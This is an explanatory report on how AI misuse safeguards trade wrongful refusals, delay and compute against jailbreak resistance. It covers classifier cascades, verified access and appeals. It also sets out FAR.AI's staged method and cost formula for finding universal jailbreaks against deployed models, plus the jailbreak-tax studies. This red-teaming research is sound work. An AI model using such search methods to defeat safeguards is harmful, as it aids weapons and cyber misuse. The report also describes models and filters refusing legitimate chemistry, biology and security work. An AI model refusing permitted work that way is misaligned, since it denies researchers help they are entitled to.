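The same filter can refuse some groups of users far more often than others. The classifiers that raised the refusal rate on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points also blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 26% of those in GPQA, which are written at graduate level. If the errors were independent, a chemist who asked ten questions like those in GPQA would have a 95% chance of at least one refusal.

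Sharma and colleagues think the classifiers did not understand the technical questions well enough to judge them. Larger classifiers generally blocked fewer of these questions while catching the same share of attacks, which supports this explanation. Probes may be more likely to block scientific requests wrongly. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, although all were set to refuse the same share of general conversations.

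Biology is difficult because legitimate work often resembles dangerous work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, gives the example of live vaccines, whose developers have to grow the pathogen they want to stop. Anthropic's update reduced biology-related fallbacks, in which an older model answers instead of Fable 5, by about 85%. The new rules still restrict areas such as virology and toxicology, so specialists in these fields probably benefit less than students or patients.

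Working researchers have continued to report refusals. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a September test with a question about removing human DNA from patients' samples before looking for microbes. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds, while Claude Opus 5 and the open-weight models answered. A molecular biologist gave the best two open-weight answers 85% and Opus 5's answer 75%. One question can't show how often Opus 5.5 refuses biologists. The same blog also reports that, in one week, an earlier Opus refused to explain what a k-mer is (a short stretch of DNA of a fixed length) yet freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses.

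Refusals also hinder security researchers. In InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, says defenders need to attack their own systems because a suspected flaw may be unreachable or harmless, and it is almost impossible to know without trying to exploit it. A filter that blocks the attempt can therefore leave a company unsure which flaws to fix first.

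Safeguards also affect small firms and individual developers. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a developer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in their own product. It found one problem, which took a single line to fix, before the safeguards stopped the work. For teams responding to a break-in, a refusal can delay the response while the attacker is still active. In *The safety penalty* (2026), Bianco calls this delay a "safety penalty" and argues that defenders need AI systems whose restrictions they control.

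These accounts come from people with a reason to complain, and they don't show how common such refusals are. But they describe refusals in the same kinds of work, and the results on chemistry questions are consistent with this.

A safeguard with a low overall rate of interference can still heavily burden a few users. In June 2026, Anthropic estimated that a separate safeguard, which limits some uses of Fable 5 in AI development, would affect about 0.03% of traffic, coming from fewer than 0.1% of organisations (quoted in Willison, 2026). If those organisations made up 0.1% of customers and sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would affect 30% of their requests. The share could be much lower if they were unusually heavy users.

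People who write in less common languages, in dialect or with unusual spelling may also be refused more often, though the evidence is indirect. Armstrong and colleagues' judge, tested in 2025, can treat garbled spelling as a sign of a jailbreak, and someone with dyslexia or a beginner in English might make similar mistakes. In 2026, Sangfor's system for updating its filter failed on attacks in a language that its generating models handled badly. The filter also needs examples of harmless requests to avoid false positives, and those models would probably write poor ones in that language.

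Sharma and colleagues altered harmless training examples in the same ways as harmful ones, which should reduce the risk of refusing harmless prompts that resemble the altered ones. Developers also need to measure refusals separately for users who write such prompts. If 2% of users wrote in a way that made a refusal ten times as likely, the overall false-positive rate would rise only from 0.05% to 0.059%.

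### Delay and computing power

Voting over altered copies of a prompt is among the defences that use the most computing. With ten copies, the main model writes ten replies for each one the user receives. The provider can produce them at the same time, so the delay grows much less than the amount of computing. But the user normally can't start reading until the vote is over.

Intent reconstruction usually adds one or two calls to a model. In the tests on small models from 2023, the average prompt took about 1.7 times as long with intention analysis and about twice as long with backtranslation. The extra calls must run one after another because each uses the previous call's output.

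A classifier that checks replies can avoid most of the delay by scoring each token as the model writes it. Otherwise, the user would have to wait for the whole reply, which would take 20 seconds for 1,000 tokens at 50 tokens a second. The first generation of Constitutional Classifiers scored replies token by token and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

When a classifier checks a reply as it streams, the system can't take back text that the user has already read, and a false positive cuts off a legitimate answer in the middle. One score above the threshold stops the reply, so a longer answer gives the classifier more chances to make a mistake. The surrounding software also has to stop the reply promptly. During Anthropic's test with paid attackers, a fault allowed participants to receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

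In a simulation by Brown and colleagues, about 99% of requests took hardly any longer with their monitor than with a standard one. The standard monitor already calls a language model for every request, so this comparison leaves out the time that call takes. The remaining 1% of requests can take noticeably longer, mainly because of the final check on related conversations. The monitor also needs more storage as the number of clusters grows. Sabolić and colleagues did not measure the delay, storage or extra model calls of their own version.

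### How a cascade saves computing power

If a cascade escalates only part of its traffic to the costly check, its average cost per request is

average cost = cheap check + escalation rate × costly check

In Cunningham and colleagues' cascade of two classifiers, the first used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. If the second used 100 units each time it ran, the cascade averaged 33 + 0.10 × 100, or about 43 units. The first classifier used more than three-quarters of this, so making the second more efficient would have saved little.

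Their final version replaced the first classifier with a probe, which needs almost no computation. In Cunningham and colleagues' worked example for the open-weight Gemma models, a probe needed roughly 20,000 times fewer calculations per token than a small separate classifier. The final version escalated 5.5% of traffic, so its average was about 0 + 0.055 × 100, or 5.5 units. This is about an eighth of 43, which matches the eightfold saving the researchers reported.

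The table sets the cost of the rebuilt first-generation system at 100 and also gives each system's refusal rate.

| System | Computing cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade of probe and exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues report that their final version uses 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, which uses the most of the four. It uses about 29 times less than the first-generation design. If that design still added about 24% to the compute needed to run the main model, the final version would add less than 1%. Some of the saving came from a newer classifier and more efficient software rather than from the cascade. Those changes had already cut the exchange classifier's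 compute to a third.

A cascade can also reduce refusals, because a request flagged by the first stage is refused only if the second stage flags it too. The probe flagged 5.5% of traffic, but the full system refused 0.05%, or about one in 110 of the flagged requests. But an attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second. If the first stage catches 95% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches only about 90%.

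The average delay is a poor guide to how long a particular user waits. Suppose the first check takes 10 milliseconds and the second takes a second. If 5.5% of traffic goes on to the second check, the average delay is 65 milliseconds, but most users wait 10 milliseconds and the rest wait just over a second. If the first check screens for biology or cybersecurity, as OpenAI's does, the users who wait longest will often be the professionals who already get the most refusals.

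### Making the trade-off less severe

A provider can reduce the harm of wrongly flagging a request by giving the user something other than a refusal. Anthropic does this with Fable 5 by falling back to an older model. At Fable 5's launch in June 2026, Anthropic reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A patient with a simple question may hardly notice the change, but a researcher who needed the stronger model may get a worse answer, and the older model has restrictions too.

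The main model could also give a partial answer. In reply to "How do phishing emails fool people?", it could explain the psychological tricks and the warning signs without writing a message that someone could send. This would give a student most of what they need while giving a fraudster little help. But a partial answer can mislead users if the model doesn't tell them it has left something out. It also works badly for someone who needs the missing detail, such as a security tester with permission to send a practice phishing email.

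Strict filters block fewer legitimate requests if the provider applies them only to a few dangerous subjects. Suppose all 100 attacks in the opening example concern one subject, which makes up 10,000 of the million requests. A filter that checks only these requests, at a false-positive rate of 0.35%, would block about 35 legitimate ones instead of 3,500. About 72% of the requests it blocked would be attacks.

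The real improvement would probably be smaller, because harmless requests on a dangerous subject are the hardest to tell from attacks. If the false-positive rate within the subject were 26%, as it was for the graduate-level chemistry questions, the filter would block about 2,600 legitimate requests, and only 3% of its blocks would be correct. A narrow filter spares most users from wrongful refusals but does little for specialists in the subject, who need some other way to get answers.

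One way to reduce refusals of legitimate requests is verified access, in which the provider checks who a user is and then relaxes some safeguards. Suppose that one in a million requests from verified users is an attack, compared with one in 10,000 from the general public. A filter that caught 90% of attacks and wrongly blocked 0.35% of legitimate requests would then block about 3,900 legitimate requests from verified users for every attack it stopped, compared with 39 from the general public. It therefore makes sense to be much less strict with verified users, provided the checks keep attackers out and attackers can't take over verified accounts.

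Anthropic and OpenAI both run such programmes for cybersecurity. According to InternetUA, OpenAI's programme covers finding vulnerabilities, analysing malicious software and testing fixes, and requires further levels of approval for riskier work such as developing exploits under controlled conditions. Anthropic also offers Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. At first, only a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers could use it.

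techtipsy objects that applicants to Anthropic's verification programme wait several business days for a reply, are asked for an identity document, must give up exemptions from data retention, and may still be turned down. A large security company can accept those conditions more easily than someone who maintains a small product alone. The programme is also little use in an emergency unless the user has applied in advance.

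People in the industry told InternetUA that, even after verification, the same request could get a full answer one day, a shortened one the next and a refusal on another. Some security teams have moved to open-weight models that they run themselves, which also keeps details of undisclosed vulnerabilities inside the company. The provider's safeguards therefore drive away some legitimate users, while determined attackers can use the same open-weight models.

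Appeals could help people who have no professional status to verify. Each successful appeal would also give the provider an example of a harmless request that its filter blocked. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues reduced false positives by adding the subjects of such requests to the list of permitted content and retraining the classifiers.

Staff could manage the appeals if few users made them. At a false-positive rate of 0.35%, a million requests produce about 3,500 mistaken blocks. If 2% of those users appealed and each case took five minutes, staff would need about six hours. But so few appeals would bias the evidence towards confident and persistent users. An appeal is also too slow for someone in the middle of a task, and users can appeal only if they know a safeguard has acted. Anthropic designed its June safeguard for AI development to be invisible to users, so the people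 it affected would have had nothing specific to appeal against.

Attackers can appeal too, so staff have to check a request before they add it to the training data as harmless. Attackers may also try to make a shared filter block legitimate users, to cause disruption or to pressure the provider into weakening the filter. In Sabolić and colleagues' experiments, an attack of this kind roughly doubled the stateful defence's false-positive rate. A provider could limit the damage by letting blocks on a whole group of requests expire unless a second review confirms them. A sudden rise in successful appeals about one subject would be a sign that such a review was needed.

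## What it costs to find a working variant against deployed models

The refusals and delays that defences cause are worth accepting only if the defences make jailbreaks much harder to find. An outsider can test this on a deployed service by sending it variants of a jailbreak prompt and recording how much money or time it takes to find one that works. Tests of a single defence aren't enough, because a deployed service combines several layers that outsiders can't inspect separately.

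FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, published a test of this kind in July 2026. It covered four leading models: Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic), GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI), Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) and Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI).

### FAR.AI's test

Timm and colleagues built 1,500 variants from their 67 techniques. Software combined techniques at random for 1,000 of them, and one experienced tester chose the combinations for the other 500. Each variant works like a template, so the software can put any request into it.

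The test set contained 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cybersecurity. Half asked for technical details with little or no legitimate use, and half stated a harmful purpose openly. Trying every variant with every request would have taken 540,000 attempts per model, so the researchers narrowed the field in stages:

1. They tried every variant on eight requests from each domain. A variant went on in a domain if it worked on at least four.
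2. They tried the survivors on 24 different requests from that domain and kept those that worked on at least half.
3. They tried the remaining variants on all 72 requests. A variant counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain if it worked on at least 75%.

Three automated judges scored each reply. An attempt succeeded only if the reply complied in detail, addressed the actual request, and contained at least about half of the harmful points on a list prepared for that request.

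| Result | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen variants | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost of finding one by random search | $58 | $278 | None found | None found |

Experience made a large difference. Against Grok, 77% of the expert's variants were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. Against Gemini, the shares were 46% and 2%. Someone who knows which techniques to combine would probably pay much lower fees than the table suggests.

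Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology against any of the four models. Filters separate from the models may explain part of this. When the researchers sent requests without a jailbreak, Gemini's service blocked nearly all the biology requests before the model replied, but almost none in the other domains, and Grok's service blocked about four-fifths of the biology requests. Such filters can't fully explain strong results, though, because GPT-5.6 Sol's service blocked hardly any chemistry requests without a jailbreak before the model replied, and still withstood every chemistry variant.

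Compared with human reviewers, the judges also wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. If the misses were spread evenly, a variant would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%, and no variant could reach that threshold in biology, where the judges missed a third of successes. The misses can't have been that even, because ten of the expert's variants did qualify in biology against the older Grok 4.3. But the missed successes still make the zeros less certain, especially in biology.

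### How FAR.AI calculated the costs

The figures of $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini are the amount spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Total spending was therefore about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. The first stage alone sent 40,000 attempts to each model for the random variants, so each universal jailbreak took, on average, more than 600 attempts on Grok and more than 2,200 on Gemini.

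A real attacker may need only one jailbreak and can stop after finding it. In an appendix, Timm and colleagues estimate the cost for an attacker who tests variants one at a time. The attacker tries each variant on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and otherwise continues to 103 requests to confirm that it is reliable. That number is large enough to distinguish a variant that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with reasonable confidence. The expected cost is

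cost = c · [8 + s · (103 − 8)] · (V / W) · R

c is the average price of an attempt, s is the share of variants that pass the first check, V is the number of variants in the pool, and W is the number expected to pass both checks. R corrects for near-duplicates.

Suppose an attempt costs 20 cents, one variant in 10 passes the first check, and one in 50 passes both. The attacker averages 17.5 attempts per variant and tries 50 variants, for a total of 875 attempts and $175. If many of the working variants are near-duplicates and R is 2, the estimate doubles to $350.

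R probably overstates the cost of an attacker's first success. It rests on Timm and colleagues' argument that ten versions of one trick leave a model less exposed than ten unrelated tricks. That is true if the developer can patch all ten versions at once, but an attacker who draws variants at random will come across one of ten near-duplicates as often as one of ten unrelated jailbreaks.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
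|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cybersecurity | $206 | $581 |

The estimated cost for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is over $14,200 in every domain. These estimates are higher than the simple averages because they discount near-duplicates and variants that barely meet the 75% threshold. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a simple average of $24 for Grok in cybersecurity.

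The dollar figures also depend heavily on the attacker's method. Without the first check, the median cost across domains rises from $164 to $925 for Grok and from $393 to $3,300 for Gemini. The models ranked in the same order under every assumption the researchers tried.

The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower bound. When no variant works, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost, so the researchers replace W with 3, using the standard "rule of three". If a share r of all possible variants works, the chance that n random ones all fail is about e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is 3. After 1,000 failures, a tester can be 95% confident that no more than 0.3% of such variants work, so an attacker would need to try at least 333 on average.

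The bound applies to the average cost of a random search with FAR.AI's toolkit. If 0.3% of variants worked, an attacker who spent a tenth of the average, or $1,420, would have about a 10% chance of finding one. The bound is the same for all four models, even though their providers charge different prices, so it can't show whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break.

### What the test left out

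The toolkit excluded attacks that revise a prompt after each reply. Timm and colleagues expect these to work better against the strongest systems, but at a much higher cost. Such omissions can matter a lot. FAR.AI's variants produced no universal jailbreak against GPT-5.5, but testers at the UK AI Security Institute had found one for its cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI may have fixed that jailbreak before FAR.AI's test, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, estimates that a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's systems, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

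The test also did not cover agents. Each variant was a single message, sometimes with a fixed follow-up, and the models had no tools. The judges checked whether replies were detailed and relevant, but not whether they were correct. A universal jailbreak in this test could therefore produce detailed instructions that don't work.

The costs exclude the attacker's labour, the work of building a toolkit, and accounts lost to bans. Gleave considers bans currently weak because resellers make new accounts cheap, and suggests requiring a minimum deposit. If an attacker lost a $100 deposit with every ban and was banned after 20 attempts on average, the 600 or so attempts needed for Grok would use up about 30 accounts and $3,000 in deposits, compared with $58 in fees.

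### How long expert attackers need

The UK AI Security Institute measures how hard a model is to jailbreak by how long its own team takes to do it. Davies reported that by December 2025 this time had risen from minutes to hours for some models, though the team had still broken every one.

The time also varied by company and subject. Some companies' latest models took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. On one model, the team needed about five hours to get answers to a narrow set of biological misuse requests, but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. FAR.AI likewise found Grok and Gemini much more resistant to jailbreaks in biology than in other subjects. Companies have concentrated their investment on a few subjects, so a model that resists biology jailbreaks for hours may still be easy to jailbreak on other subjects.

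Working hours reflect the thought and skill that API fees leave out, but they depend on the team. The institute's testers had two years of experience and a stock of earlier attacks, so a novice might take far longer. The team also keeps improving, so a model that takes it seven hours to break in 2026 may be better defended than one that took seven hours in 2025.

A single search also gives a poor estimate of the average search time. If testers find jailbreaks at random at a constant rate, a search that took seven hours is consistent with an average anywhere from about two hours to more than a hundred. The rise from minutes to hours is too large to explain by luck alone, but the exact ratio is unreliable.

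### Newer models

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by the AI security testing company Gray Swan, reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds against models released since FAR.AI's test. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026, this was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, it was 5.7% and 6.2%. Both models did slightly worse in biology than in chemistry, unlike the models FAR.AI found weak. This difference may reflect different attacks or a different standard for success.

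These rates can't be converted into FAR.AI's prices, because a break in Gray Swan's test doesn't have to be universal, and a single-attempt average doesn't show how much success varies between requests.

Gray Swan also ran a public contest from 16 to 27 November. Its 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts against 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, broke any model, and they averaged 133 successes each. Because most participants never succeeded, the overall rate understates how often the skilled minority's attempts worked.

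Rankings also change quickly. In August, the security company F5 (2026) reported that Fable 5 had entered its leaderboard at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. In a later version of F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 was third and Fable 5.1 seventh. Their order means little, because their scores for resistance to common attacks differ by only one point. But the newer Grok's rise suggests that FAR.AI's July prices may already be out of date for SpaceXAI's models.

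A provider can also raise the cost of finding a working variant by refusing more legitimate requests, but none of these cost measures would show those extra refusals. Fable 5's service blocked every plain request in FAR.AI's test before the model replied, but Gleave says it also switched to an older model when asked how sake ferments. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduces an index that combines refusals of harmful requests, including disguised ones, with answers to harmless requests.

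### Moving to a weaker model

Making one model expensive to break does little good if an attacker can get the same help from another. FAR.AI argues in its announcement that someone refused by one model will probably try several, so security depends greatly on the weakest capable model available. If all four models could help equally with a particular cyberattack, making Fable 5 ten times as costly to break wouldn't protect the victim, because the attacker could still break Grok for about $206. Raising Grok's cost to Gemini's level would nearly triple what the attacker has to pay.

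Open-weight models make this problem worse. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (May 2026) reported that low-skill attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. Gleave says FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open-weight model. He expects that if every American developer adopted the best available safeguards, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models, most of which come from China.

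Attackers can switch models, but none of these tests measured how often they do. Trying several hosted services takes time and gives each provider a chance to notice the attempts. A weaker model may be unable to help, so strong safeguards on the best model still keep attackers from using capabilities that only it has. F5 reports that this advantage is shrinking because open models are catching up in capability while the gap in security stays the same.

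### What a jailbroken model can still do

Even a successful jailbreak may reduce the quality of the answer, an effect that researchers call the jailbreak tax. It is hard to measure on harmful requests, because someone has to check whether the instructions would work. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using models trained to refuse harmless questions, such as maths problems, whose answers are easy to mark. Some jailbreaks made the models answer but cut their accuracy by as much as 92%. The researchers compared Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and concluded that greater capability didn't reduce the loss.

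Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, reached a different conclusion with newer models. They tested Claude models under 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions, mostly in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal score on average, while the much more capable Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% at maximum thinking effort. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 still outscored Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on every set.

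Most of the jailbreaks encoded the request and the reply, and the weaker models often failed to decode them. This helps explain why the tax shrank as models improved. It also means that a developer can't count on stronger filters to force attackers to use jailbreaks that make the model's answers worse. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated search that had beaten Anthropic's classifiers, lowered Opus 4.6's score by only about 2%.

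Jailbreaks still reduce models' performance on some kinds of work. Across all the models, they reduced scores by 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and by 12% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, the score of a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training fell by 40%. An attacker may therefore lose almost nothing when asking for a fact but much more when the model has to carry out a long, complicated project.

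Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic advise developers not to rely on the tax to argue that a model is safe. The advice seems sound, since the loss was smallest in the models with the most dangerous abilities. However, their experiment covered only Claude, so it doesn't show how accurate Grok's or Gemini's jailbroken answers were in FAR.AI's test.

### Dollars, hours, attempts and compute

| Measure | Main use | Main weakness |
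|---|---|---|
| Dollars | Comparison with an attacker's budget | Depends on prices and often leaves out labour and lost accounts |
| Hours | Includes skill and planning | Depends on who attacks |
| Attempts | Easy to count on any hosted service | Treats cheap and costly attempts as equal |
| Compute | Comparison of automated attacks on the same model | Unknown for most closed models |

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) argue for measuring the effort of an attack in compute. Suppose one model answers a harmful request immediately and another refuses nine times before answering. Both have an attack success rate of 100% at ten attempts, although the second took ten times the effort. Attempts can also differ in how much compute they use. An attack that uses a ready-made framing needs one reply from the model, while one that searches for a gibberish ending to the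 prompt may test more than a hundred candidates before each reply.

The researchers count arithmetic operations. A model with N parameters needs about 2NL operations to process L tokens, so a 250-token reply from a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 4 trillion. They plot the share of requests on which the attack succeeds against the average number of operations used, and report the number of operations at which that share reaches 50%.

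On one small model without safety training, both kinds of attack succeeded on every request within ten attempts, but the gibberish search used 6.4 times as much compute to reach a 50% success rate. The compute needed can also vary widely by subject, so an average over all subjects would hide how little the least-protected one takes. On a safety-trained Qwen model, breaking half the requests took about five times as much compute for the best-protected subject as for the worst-protected one.

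Compute is a less useful measure of resistance when models differ in size. When Ehghaghi and colleagues moved from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to one with 7 billion, the compute needed for the gibberish search rose twentyfold. Most of that increase comes from the larger model needing roughly 15 times as much compute to run, rather than from better resistance. With ready-made framings, the success rate within ten attempts fell only from 99% to 94%. The experiments used open-weight models with at most 8 billion parameters and allowed no more than ten attempts, so they provide little evidence of how much compute it would take to break a large hosted system.

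A customer of a hosted service also pays the provider's price for a reply, regardless of what the reply costs to compute. *Fair ASR* (2026) therefore compares attacks by the number of calls they make to the target model. It notes that outsiders generally can't find out how much compute a closed model uses, and that a single compute total combines resources with different practical limits. For example, an attacker might have plenty of computing power at home but only a few accounts.

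A developer can measure a defence by how much it increases the effort needed per success, whatever unit that effort is measured in. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average effort per request by the attack success rate, then compares the result with that for the undefended model. Suppose attackers average 20 attempts per request against the undefended model and succeed on half the requests, so each success takes 40 attempts. If they average 45 attempts against the defended model and succeed on 15% of requests, each success takes 300 attempts, or 7.5 times as many. The ratio is meaningful only if the attackers adapt to the defence, since otherwise it mostly measures how poorly old attacks work on a new system.

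None of these units measures how much harm a success enables. A $200 jailbreak that reveals what a search engine would also find matters less than a $10,000 one that helps a novice build a weapon. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed in November 2026 to grade jailbreaks by the capability they add, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. The cost of finding a variant would be only part of such a grade.
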